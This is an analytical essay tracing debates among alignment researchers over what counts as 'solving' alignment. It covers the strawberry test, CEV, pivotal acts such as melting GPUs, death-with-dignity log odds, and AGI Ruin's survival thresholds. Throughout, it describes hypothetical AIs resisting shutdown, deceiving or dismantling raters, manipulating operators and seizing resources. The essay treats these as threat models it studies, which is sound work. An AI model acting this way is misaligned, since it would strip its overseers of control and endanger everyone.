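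Restraint is difficult because the other two parts of the task work against it. In the Harris interview, Yudkowsky said the AI could make the strawberries more certain to reach the plate by building more superintelligences to help, stopping people from switching it off, or putting giant fortresses around the fruit. It could do these things without any ill will towards anyone.

Soares argued that success in training would not show that alignment is easy. He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to follow goals given in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master physics and bioengineering. Its skills carry over to new situations, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not. Soares called this the "sharp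 left turn". In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, much as counting apples and counting pebbles teach the same arithmetic, but he saw nothing comparable that would pull an AI's goals towards those of its makers.

### How the test relates to survival

An AI could pass the strawberry test without knowing what makes a life good or a society just, and the world would be unchanged except for two more strawberries. Human values matter to the test only because the AI must not cause a disaster, so the standard it sets is survival. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky asked for no more than "a significant chance of there being any survivors". That same month, Soares was willing to call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

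Taken literally, the test is stricter than either of these standards. An AI that ruined one country while making the strawberries would fail, even though most people would survive. Passing the test also wouldn't save anyone, because making two strawberries would not stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. The task stands in for a pivotal act, a large action that would stop rivals from doing so.

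Bensinger made the connection explicit in June 2022, in comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He used "strawberry alignment" to mean the ability to use an AGI safely and reliably for a task like this one, and "CEV alignment" to mean the ability to have it carry out something like CEV. He thought strawberry alignment was vastly easier, and similar in kind and difficulty to what a pivotal act would require. If people knew how to achieve it, he would give humanity "double-digit odds of surviving and flourishing", though somebody would still have to build the AI and use it well.

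### Would a well-aligned AI stand by?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post that even an aligned AI might fail the strawberry task. Almost two people die every second, and while the AI does nothing, other developers may be getting closer to building an AI that kills everyone. An AI that cared about human life would have good reason to intervene. Turner concluded that the strawberry problem might be harder than the problem people must solve to survive.

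MIRI would probably answer that nobody should trust the first AGI to decide when to intervene. If it is slightly wrong about what helps people, its operators need it to stay idle when told to. This is a good reason to want restraint, but Turner's point about the test still holds. A kind AI that refused to stay idle would fail the test but leave everyone alive, so even proof that the strawberry problem is insoluble would not show that humanity is doomed.

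Turner also thought the goal itself was unnatural. He expected AIs to acquire values through reinforcement learning, by trial and reward, much as he believed people do. Habits that had earned a reward would grow into plans, and the AI would return to those plans. An AI that had bred one puppy would look for a way to breed another and would protect itself so that it could, so training it to stop after one would be difficult. He therefore expected an AI that makes lots of dogs to be far easier to build than one that copies a single strawberry and stops. Plenty of humans care about dogs, so intelligent beings can come to have that goal.

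Turner and Soares thus agree that requiring the AI to stop makes the task harder, though Soares also considered directing a capable AGI towards a chosen goal a core difficulty. Turner's alternative is easier partly because it doesn't require the AI to stop, and an AI that wanted ever more dogs would have the usual reasons to take resources from people. His comparison supports the narrower claim that researchers may learn more about directing an AI by studying goals that intelligent beings are known to acquire.

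Later that year, Turner returned to the question of direction in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He described how training might produce an AI that comes to care about diamonds before it is intelligent and still cares about them afterward. He acknowledged uncertainties but thought they "feel more like normal problems" than impossible ones. Soares doubted that the method would work, because he expected the AI to pick up only fragments of the intended goal and eventually fill the universe with something that was not quite diamond. Even if it did work, he thought, it would teach people little about how to aim a powerful mind. Turner's story was a thought experiment, so it could show at most that such training might work.

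Another commenter asked what "nothing else" could mean when the atoms for the strawberries must come from somewhere and the research must use energy. The commenter preferred the Wozniak test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee, because anyone can check whether the robot has affected anything outside the house. A defender of the strawberry test answered that the AI could have a room full of materials, or a football stadium if necessary, as long as it did not steer the large-scale state of the world. The defender thought making coffee would be too easy, since a person could attach a camera to the robot and drive it by remote control. The strawberry task is meant to be beyond what people can do or closely supervise.

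Another critic thought a set of narrow AI tools, none of them generally intelligent, could copy a strawberry, so someone might complete the task without solving the problem Yudkowsky had in mind. He could reply by choosing a harder task, since his argument doesn't depend on strawberries in particular. The objection would be more serious if narrow tools could also carry out a pivotal act, because then people would not need to align an AGI to end the danger.

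### Are human values a simpler target?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, argued in the June 2022 thread that extrapolating what humanity wants might be simpler than putting a strawberry on a plate. The strawberry task has to be done "without undesirable side effects", and which effects are undesirable depends on a great deal of what people care about. For example, people would accept a little waste heat but not a little nerve gas.

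By contrast, she expected the idea of an agent's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, to have a fairly short mathematical definition. The builders would not have to write out a person's values. They would define what it is for any agent to have values, indicate the right person, and leave the AI to work out the rest. Kosoy was relying on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of its shortest description. With K for that length, her conjecture is roughly:

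K(strawberry task) + K(undesirable side effects) > K(utility function of an agent) + K(which agent)

The content of human values is missing from the right-hand side because the AI learns it from evidence.

Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and knew what it was, they would not need CEV. A paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, could build another maximiser to help it, but people cannot hand over their values like that. An AI would have to infer what they want in situations nobody has faced, using data from a time when it was still too weak to be dangerous. It would also have no reliable measurement to check its answers against, because a powerful AI could deceive the people rating them or physically take those people apart.

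He believed there is a truth about what people want, and described CEV as his long, informal attempt to say what it is. But he thought CEV would be "much, much, much more difficult" than corrigibility to train into a dangerously intelligent system from safe data. That month he also said he thought neither approach would work with the methods then available.

The reply is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky said in 2018. He told Harris that getting two strawberries without destroying the universe was "90% of the work, if not 99%". If so, adding human values would increase the work by a ninth at most. Both statements could be true if the earlier one is about the total amount of research and the reply is about the chance of success on a first attempt. Soares thought working out how to aim an AGI at all was harder than choosing the target, but he still called CEV prohibitively difficult for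 a first AGI that people would have to deploy in a hurry. Yudkowsky may have meant the same, or he may have become more pessimistic about CEV.

Kosoy and Yudkowsky also measured different things. She compared the lengths of two descriptions, while he compared how hard it is to train two properties into a machine. A short definition of human values is of little use if nobody can make an AI pursue those values, even if the AI understands them. Soares wrote in advance that he would not take a language model's skill at moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy, because knowing the right answer does not make a system act on it.

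Kosoy answered the worry about deceived raters by proposing an AI that works out which programs the physical universe was running before anyone switched the AI on. Some of those programs, including human beings, are agents with approximately definite utility functions, and the AI serves those agents. It gains nothing by tricking or dissecting a person, because that cannot change which program was running earlier. It can also better predict what people would want in new situations, because it infers the whole program instead of copying particular actions.

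The proposal depends on exact definitions of "running" and "agent", which Kosoy hoped to get from her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. She said it provided them to a first approximation, with some caveats. She also conceded that if people built AGI with deep learning, they might not know where to fit the theory in, because they do not understand what such systems are doing inside. Her proposal shows that the tampering Yudkowsky feared can be avoided in principle, but not that people could train a real system to avoid it, which was what he had asked about.

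Bensinger still thought a limited task was easier, but agreed that her point about side effects meant it was "not necessarily strictly easier". Another commenter later suggested avoiding the problem by giving the AI a fixed budget of resources, within which it would either copy the strawberry or report that it cannot. A budget requires no theory of value, but it is not a safe substitute for one, because a dangerous germ can be made from very little material.

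Some people doubted that restraint would last as an AI became more capable. One commenter on Soares's post expected corrigibility to carry over very badly to new situations, but expected the ways people weigh their values against each other to carry over very well. If that is right, values might be the safer target even if they are harder to describe. A later review, Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), sets out the general case that alignment carries over further than capabilities. Byrnes traced the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much an AI does on its own and how much people supervise it, and ended up mostly pessimistic. The optimistic case is weaker for an AI working largely unsupervised, as one would be if it were inventing biotechnology that no human understands.

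### Time pressure

Bensinger had two further arguments that did not depend on the one about complexity. Even if corrigibility turned out to be harder than CEV, he did not think anyone could have CEV fully working within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI. He expected them to have only that long before someone else destroyed the world, unless they used a limited AI to prevent it. He considered every option a gamble, but thought the limited ones could realistically succeed in that time.

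Mitchell Porter, another participant in the thread, proposed that researchers complete the theory of CEV and publish it widely before anyone built AGI, so that whoever built it first would know what to do. Kosoy also hoped that most of the progress would come before AGI. Bensinger said he could imagine endorsing such a plan if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he put most of his probability on scenarios like 8 or 25 years. He also expected people to need decades of experience with working AGIs before they could get CEV right.

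The time argument therefore depends on a forecast and on a view about what people can learn in advance. If AGI is near and CEV takes practical experience, CEV cannot be the first target. Someone who thinks CEV can be worked out mostly through theory can accept Bensinger's forecast and still prefer to work on CEV now. The argument also doesn't show that people will manage strawberry alignment in time. Bensinger thought short timelines made strawberry alignment look harder too, though less so than CEV.

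### Nearly correct values and a nearly correct task

His other argument was that a rushed CEV that was only 95% correct would carry "far larger s-risks" than an equally imperfect strawberry AI that did not model its operators. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He did not explain why, but presumably an AI pursuing human values would use its power to arrange the lives of conscious beings, so its errors would affect them. An AI that thought only about strawberries might kill people, but would have no reason to keep them alive in misery.

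Kosoy asked whether he meant that such a future was likely, or that even a tiny chance of it was terrifying. She was inclined to agree with the second but not the first. She could imagine an AI that recognized that people want some pain in their lives but badly misjudged how much. She could also imagine one that put people's wish not to die above everything else and preserved them forever in complete sensory deprivation. Neither seemed very likely to her.

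Another commenter pointed out that a great deal depends on what "95% correct" means. Suppose the AI's estimate of how good each possible future is, on a scale from 0 to 1, is never wrong by more than 0.05. Let V be a future's true value and E the AI's estimate, and let the AI choose the future with the highest E. Then:

V(chosen) ≥ E(chosen) − 0.05 ≥ E(best) − 0.05 ≥ V(best) − 0.10

The result is at most a tenth of the scale worse than the best possible future, which is hardly a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the estimate is exactly right for 95% of futures and much too high for the other 5%. The AI would go wrong more than one time in twenty, because it looks for the highest estimate and so would tend to choose futures it had overrated, some of which might be terrible. Bensinger's warning applies to this second kind of error, and he gave no argument that a rushed CEV would have it.

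The same commenter thought people might be able to fix a nearly correct CEV. People want to be able to correct their AIs, so an AI that had learned most of what they want might let them correct the rest. But the commenter would not rely on this without much more theory and evidence.

Bensinger suggested that a nearly correct strawberry AI might fail more gently if it could think only about certain things, such as structures smaller than 10 micrometres or a particular five cubic feet of space. The other commenter objected that an AI optimising one small volume and ignoring everything else could still do enormous damage outside it, for example by releasing as much heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening in an extremely intelligent system, but he was imagining one that was only slightly superhuman, thought only about its patch of space, and wanted to build the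 intended machine. People could put it in Antarctica, or perhaps on the Moon, and watch for waste products. An AI that never thought about its operators would not be trying to outwit them, so they would have a better chance of noticing a problem and shutting it down.

He did not know what research would give people that kind of control over an AI's thoughts. He compares a CEV with unknown errors to a limited AI whose most important safeguards are assumed to work, and part of the limited AI's advantage comes from that assumption. Without those safeguards, a strawberry AI that was 95% correct might build the fortresses from Yudkowsky's example.

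The argument also cannot rest on survival alone. Under a strict survival criterion, keeping people in sensory deprivation forever is better than a failed strawberry AI killing them. Bensinger's preference for the limited task makes sense only if some futures with survivors are worse than extinction.

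## Late 2021 to April 2022: survival becomes the measure of progress

By late 2021 Yudkowsky believed that researchers were far from being able to align even a limited AI. He still wanted one that could carry out a pivotal act to stop everyone else from causing disaster, but he said little about what should happen afterwards. In April 2022 he proposed that people judge their work by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival, which he thought were very poor.

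### Performing a pivotal act "without killing everybody"

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in online chats that Soares moderated. MIRI published the transcripts late that year. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two, partly because he expected AIs to eventually do most of the alignment work.

In the best case, Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI and could choose not to make it more powerful. After that, he thought, too many people would have the code, and one of them would turn up the AGI's intelligence and destroy the world. Someone therefore had to use an early AGI to prevent this "without killing everybody". He knew of no act that would prevent it without such an AI, and said that if there were one, people could go and do it right away.

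He wanted the least dangerous act that was still powerful enough. His public example was releasing tiny self-replicating machines into the open air to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He said he would not choose this act, because the machines would have to cope with the complicated outside world, and making them safe would take far more work than necessary. But the example showed roughly how powerful the act had to be, and how far it was from anything politicians would consider. He said the act he had in mind was easier to align and just as unacceptable politically. Using a stand-in let him tell outraged listeners that he didn't plan to melt GPUs. Because he didn't name his preferred act, nobody could check whether it was safer.

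Ngo suggested an AI that would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having an AI design molecular machines, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He guessed that about 98% of the first workable solution would be keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need, and the rest would be getting it to think about one dangerous subject without coming up with a strategy that kills people. He thought an AI that only proved theorems would be much safer, and he would have switched to that plan at once if anyone could name a theorem whose proof would save the world.

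The AI would also have to be extremely reliable. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that it could hardly be allowed to finish a single such thought.

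### Did the framing assume doom?

Yudkowsky asked Ngo which of his beliefs about alignment came from knowledge rather than just ignorance of the difficulties. Ngo thought this was fair, but said that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that on this view the world ends unless someone can name a decisive act and a safe way to perform it, so all uncertainty counts against survival. Ngo expected the first AIs of about human ability to create great wealth and many scientific advances, in a world that took AGI much more seriously, and he was unsure what would happen after that.

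Ngo offered two other candidates. AI could help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work on one together, without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it could provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never agree to strict enough monitoring. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align. This answer is less convincing for demonstrations, since showing leaders a real danger doesn't require manipulating them. Ngo preferred to discuss how AIs think and did not pursue the politics further.

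Yudkowsky was annoyed when people took him for a fatalist. When Ngo wrote in a summary that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". His forecast assumed that people carried on much as they were, in which case they seemed to be "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving", barring a miracle. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. He thought that people with this book could build a superintelligence to almost any specification, even one that believed 2 + 2 = 5, but he didn't think they had time to discover the methods themselves.

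In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (November 2021), Yudkowsky said people should try to "die with more dignity on the mainline", the course of events he thought most likely. Doing so would leave them better placed to take advantage of a "miracle", by which he meant a surprise that made the problem easier than he expected. He blamed the grim outlook on technical difficulties more than on politics. He thought that even several major governments acting together could not stop someone else from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

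### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky turned this remark into a general proposal. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that he expected nobody else to solve it in time, and that survival was unattainable. He suggested that people instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI warns that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers go ahead anyway, because the evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind. Everyone dies, but Yudkowsky thought this was more dignified than if nobody had looked for such signs.

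He gave dignity a unit, humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are p divided by (1 − p). Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives an answer in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

- Going from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1:999 to 2:998, which almost exactly doubles them and so adds one bit.
- Going from 50% to about 67% changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which also adds one bit.

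Doubling the odds of success adds about 167 times as many percentage points when the starting chance is 50% as when it is 0.1%. Someone who measures progress in percentage points will therefore see little reason to work on a problem with a 0.1% chance of success. In log odds, doubling the odds counts as the same amount of progress from any starting chance.

The case for counting this way is that separate improvements can multiply. Starting from 0.1%, ten doublings of the odds bring the probability of survival to just over 50%. The first doubling adds only 0.1 percentage points, while the last raises the probability from about 34% to 51%, but the last has such a large effect only because of the nine before it. People who gave up because their own contribution looked negligible would make a later success less likely.

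If two projects start from the same odds of survival, the one that adds more bits also adds more percentage points, so the unit does not change which project is better. Measuring in bits only makes small gains easier to see and care about. Yudkowsky wanted this because he worried that people would lose motivation if doubling the chance of survival only took it "from 0% to 0%".

Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic before, to argue for giving up. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote for MIRI in 2017, is about a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods and whose head doesn't take security seriously. A security expert estimates that some tactful advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, a gain of more than two bits. The chance of success would still round to 0.0%, so she recommends putting the effort elsewhere. If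 the project had started at 15%, it could have made sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. Yudkowsky did not explain why the same curve now called for persistence. The most likely reason is that investors can switch to another drone company, while people have no other planet to move to.

He did apply some of the older reasoning to himself. He had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where each bit adds most to the probability. Now he was trying a little less hard and taking some time off.

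Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage false hope, such as assuming that a plan will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. He said people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, has a plan for only 0.8% of cases. If a miracle came, he expected it to help those who had kept working on the problem as it really was. He rejected lying about the odds, and thought desperate unethical schemes would not save the world anyway.

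### What was the joke?

The post's date and its title, which announced death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, confused readers. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, but tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion, although he did not mean "0%" literally. In another thread, Bensinger said he would be "shocked beyond shocked" if Yudkowsky put the chance of success as low as one in a billion.

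The title was partly true. The largest group of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on its decisions, thought success was very unlikely, and MIRI made decisions accordingly. But MIRI did not require its staff to agree or to think in terms of dignity, and it had not given up on reducing the risk. When Bensinger surveyed researchers about existential risk from AI in 2021, the five from MIRI who replied put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He warned that such a small sample might not represent MIRI, but it shows that some of Yudkowsky's colleagues were much less pessimistic than he was.

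### Did Yudkowsky give up on survival?

He had stopped expecting humanity to survive, but he still wanted it to. He called it ridiculous to think that dignity meant accepting death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle, because that would not improve humanity's odds. He agreed that with enough dignity humanity might not die, though he advised people not to get their hopes up.

It is less clear whether Yudkowsky wanted only survival. Bensinger described the proposal as another way of saying that people should maximise the chance that humanity will "survive and produce a flourishing civilization". That is a higher standard than the unit in the post, which counts only survival. A plan that saved everyone but left them under permanent tyranny would earn a lot of dignity by Yudkowsky's unit and very little by Bensinger's description. Bensinger did not say that Yudkowsky had approved this description,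 though Yudkowsky had approved the comment about the jokes. Still, the two worked closely together, and Yudkowsky did not say in the post that he had stopped caring about what came after survival. He may have thought the distinction made no practical difference while survival was so unlikely.

### Ladish: the same strategy with a different attitude

Some readers hated the slogan. One commenter replied that trying to "help humanity die with dignity" amounted emotionally to giving up, whatever the odds were. Jeffrey Ladish (2022) made a similar complaint and offered an alternative in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, and objected only to the attitude and its name.

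Ladish took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will probably lose if they play safely and try to limit the damage. They have a better chance if they work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if one of them will turn up. Ladish wrote of his own proposal and Yudkowsky's, "I think the strategy is identical". But a player looking for outs is still trying to win, whereas "dying with dignity" made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about patients choosing to end their lives.

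Yudkowsky had warned against betting everything on a comfortable improbability, and Ladish knew his own slogan might encourage this. He said people without a real out should look for one, not settle for the closest thing they had. Several commenters thought this advice was too weak. They pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly believes they have found the only one may do something drastic and ruin chances they never noticed. Another commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way.

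In the comments, Ladish answered that the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had hurt their motivation. One critic accepted this but noted that a plan to do enormous damage is much easier to devise than a plan to solve alignment, so even a few badly influenced readers could outweigh many who were encouraged. Both sides were guessing about how readers would react, and one researcher's experience does not settle the question. Ladish was confident only that his slogan worked better for him and people like him.

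A commenter who defended Yudkowsky's slogan said it could help people choose between plans. If every plan seems to have a 0% chance of success, asking which is most likely to work doesn't help them choose. They may still be able to tell which is more dignified, and they will choose the better plan if their sense of dignity tracks real improvements in the odds. The argument depends on that condition, which nobody had tested.

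### Karnofsky: better odds, even without much competence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputed the odds. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even with very little dignity, in a future where the groups working on existential risk from AI barely grew in size or influence and had no surprising insights. His estimate was for avoiding takeover rather than extinction, and he noted further risks beyond takeover.

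In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, developers first build AIs of roughly human ability. Because these AIs have learned mostly by predicting human writing, they have a good idea of what a supervisor would want, and a little more training may be enough to make them act on it. Developers might also train some AIs to look for dangers in others. Karnofsky thought alignment at this level might be easy, but also found it plausible that it would be "fiendishly hard". He expected later systems to learn more from being rewarded for results, which would make alignment harder. Developers have since begun to rely more on this kind of training.

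Large numbers of safe AIs could then work on alignment for more powerful systems. They might find a cheap method that everyone adopts, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls. Ngo had proposed similar ideas, which Yudkowsky had rejected. Karnofsky accepted that far more capable AIs might follow human-level ones within months, but thought that a large workforce of AIs could do a great deal in that time. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he couldn't think of anything an AI barely smarter than a human could do to end the danger. Much of the disagreement about the odds is about how useful these early AIs would be before more dangerous ones replaced them.

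Karnofsky listed three common arguments that his scenario was hopeless: AIs might become far more powerful than their supervisors too quickly, they might develop ambitious and unwanted goals even at human-level ability, and a few hostile AIs might be able to defeat many friendly ones. He thought each argument was less than 50% likely to be right, but disaster could still be likely overall. If each had a 40% chance of being right, the three were independent, and disaster would follow if any one were right, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 22%.

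Even so, a chance of survival in that range would change how much each bit of improvement is worth. One bit adds a tenth of a percentage point to a 0.1% chance, but about eight points to a 10% chance. Karnofsky therefore saw no need to wait for a miracle or a brilliant new theory. He thought better security, better monitoring and good relations with regulators could all help noticeably. He suspected that some people preferred to believe only in intellectual breakthroughs because they disliked work like public relations.

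He also argued that "Luck could be enough" should be the starting assumption, and that those who were sure of doom had to prove their case. He wrote that most successful human projects look like a mess from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. A reader replied that the people who introduce powerful new technologies have rarely foreseen the harm they would do, and named social media and the modern food industry. On that view, a good outcome would require people to become much better at controlling technology than they have ever been. Yudkowsky would probably object, as he had to Ngo, that with a sufficiently powerful AI "one mistake kills you". The people who eradicated smallpox could make mistakes and try again, so their success is encouraging only if humanity can also survive its early mistakes with AI.

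## June 2022: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment"

Two months after he proposed death with dignity, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, forty-three points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed, so he settled for a badly organised one, which seemed to him slightly more dignified than publishing nothing. In remark −2, one of three that precede the list, he set out how much he was asking of alignment. MIRI later put an edition on its website with the same passage and a few changes of wording elsewhere.

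### What Yudkowsky was not asking for

He began with four things that he did not mean by alignment:

- "Provable" alignment, or any other ideal. MIRI's 2014 agenda had set a higher bar, asking for a solid theoretical understanding of the system.
- Total alignment of a superintelligence with exact human values. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his target of 2004, was an attempt to get close to this.
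- An AI that argues well about moral dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. Later in the passage he dismissed trolley problems, which ask whether to kill one person to save several, as uninteresting here.
- Absolute certainty that the AI will not kill everyone.

He presumably ruled these out first because they give people a way to dismiss the problem. Someone who thinks the pessimists want a flawless AI can agree that nobody will build one, and still expect a flawed AI to do well enough. Yudkowsky thought people were not on course to get even a flawed AI that did well enough. He wrote that anyone who took him to be asking for more had "failed at reading comprehension". This was a little harsh on readers who remembered his earlier work, because in 2004 he had counted a project that gave its AI a bad purpose as a complete failure, even if it had solved every technical problem.

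In remark −1, Yudkowsky denied that alignment was impossible in principle. He thought people with the textbook from the future that he had described to Ngo could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing ideas to a change in neural network design. For decades most networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and carry training signals badly through many layers. Researchers later took up a much simpler function, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked far better. Yudkowsky expected that alignment also had simple methods that would work far better, but that people would have to manage without them.

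They would also have to succeed on what he called the first critical try, the first time an AI is intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. People usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and he thought they could solve alignment that way if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. When he called it too difficult, he meant too difficult to solve in time and on the first try.

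### Four standards in one passage

The rest of remark −2 is about what he would accept. He described it in several ways, as if they all came to the same thing:

- The AI is "less than roughly certain to kill everybody". He repeated this at the end of the passage as a "significant chance" that anyone survives.
- The AI has a chance of less than 50% of killing more than a billion people.
- There are survivors.
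- People have "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI will not kill everyone.

The 50% limit is much stricter than the demand for less than near-certainty. An AI that kills everyone also kills more than a billion people, so if D is the number of deaths:

P(everyone dies) ≤ P(D > 1 billion) < 50%

An AI that meets the 50% limit is therefore well below near-certainty. But an AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone is arguably below near-certainty too, and it far exceeds the limit.

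In the same passage as the slogan, Yudkowsky said that he was looking only at "prospective results", which suggests that he cared about the chances of survival before anyone switched the AI on. Taken literally, the slogan depends on whether anyone actually survives. If an AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone left people alive by luck, its makers would count as having solved alignment, which Yudkowsky can hardly have meant.

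The demand for justified belief concerns the makers' evidence. They might have good reasons for thinking their AI safe and be wrong, or build a safe AI without being able to tell. Yudkowsky did not say how confident they had to be. He also no longer cared how the AI worked or how they had arrived at it, whereas in 2017 MIRI had wanted developers who understood what problem each part of their system was working on. He may not have given up much in practice, though. Nobody can test a dangerous AI by letting it try to kill everyone, so it is hard to see how the makers could justify their belief without understanding a good deal about the system.

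### The sponge

An AI could meet all four standards by doing nothing. In point 5 of the list, Yudkowsky gave a sponge as an example of an object that does nothing dangerous. He had used Google Maps and a painted rock as similar examples on Arbital. A sponge is safe, but it "does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". He used Facebook's research laboratory as an example of a competitor that dismissed talk of safety and would catch up with the leader.

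The AI must therefore also be useful, which for Yudkowsky still meant powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act. In point 7 he argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not carry out such an act. People would need a system that can work out things they cannot, and he thought weakness alone would not make such a system safe. He compared a working pivotal AI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless people design and operate it to prevent that.

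In remark −2 he mentioned usefulness in only two of his formulations. In one, the AI had to carry out a "pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. In the other, the belief that an AI would spare people had to be about a "pivotally useful" one. The famous sentence about survivors has no such condition. MIRI made the condition more explicit in the edition on its website. Point 6 originally began by saying that people need to align the performance of some large task. It now begins "Success in AI alignment means aligning the performance of some large task", so usefulness has become part of the definition of success. The edition also replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in several places.

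Whether usefulness is an extra requirement depends on when one counts the survivors. A sponge leaves everyone alive today, but if Yudkowsky is right about the competitors, nobody will be alive once they have all built their own systems. In that case, someone who cares only about eventual survival will also want a pivotal act. The requirement follows from the survival-level criterion combined with a forecast about what other developers will do, so a person who rejects the forecast can accept the criterion without the requirement.

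### Four invented AIs

Four invented AIs show how far apart the standards are. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and the makers of each AI know the figures given here:

- Longshot has a 95% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise it performs a pivotal act and harms nobody.
- Remnant performs a pivotal act and is certain to leave exactly a million people alive.
- Gamble has a 40% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise it performs a pivotal act and harms nobody.
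- Sponge harms nobody and prevents nothing.

| AI | Less than near-certain to kill everyone? | Under 50% chance of killing over a billion? | Any survivors? | Justified belief that it will not kill everyone? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longshot | Arguably | No | 5% chance | No | 5% chance |
| Remnant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gamble | Yes | Yes | 60% chance | Doubtful | 60% chance |
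| Sponge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Remnant kills 7,999 of every 8,000 people, but by the slogan's standard its makers have solved alignment. Gamble meets the 50% limit and Remnant doesn't, but Gamble has a 40% chance of leaving no survivors. The expected number of deaths is 3.2 billion for Gamble and almost 8 billion for Remnant. Remnant still scores higher in Yudkowsky's unit of dignity, the log odds of survival. Gamble's log odds are about 0.6 bits, from odds of 60:40, while Remnant's are infinite because some people are certain to survive. Someone applying Bostrom's maxipok rule would need to know whether the million survivors could recover and have a say in their future, or would live under an AI's rule.

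Longshot is hard to classify because the wording is imprecise. Its makers could hardly claim to believe that it won't kill everyone, since it leaves only a 5% chance of survival. But if humanity's chance would otherwise be 0.1%, Longshot makes survival fifty times as likely, which Yudkowsky might well have called significant.

So these are four different standards. He probably didn't bother to separate them because he didn't expect anyone to face such choices. Remnant is especially artificial. MIRI's introduction to its edition gives the usual example of a paperclip maximiser, which kills people to make paperclips out of their atoms. Such an AI would have no reason to spare the last million. Makers who could get an AI to stop there could presumably have got it to stop much sooner.

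Readers who restated the passage merged the standards in different ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, published later that June, kept the pivotal task and the 50% limit and explained them as "Anything short of mass death, and we'll take it." Remnant fails this version but passes Yudkowsky's slogan. The reader's guide *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* has the heading "An AI is aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe". An AI that kept everyone alive in a permanent prison would fail that standard, but Yudkowsky had set no such condition in the passage.

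### Is the rest easy once extinction is less than certain?

Yudkowsky wrote that practically all of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting the chance of killing literally everyone below certainty, and that anyone who had got that far could probably reach "under a 5% chance with only slightly more effort". If he is right, the same research would meet every threshold and it hardly matters which one people choose, but if he is wrong, it matters a great deal whether one would switch on Gamble.

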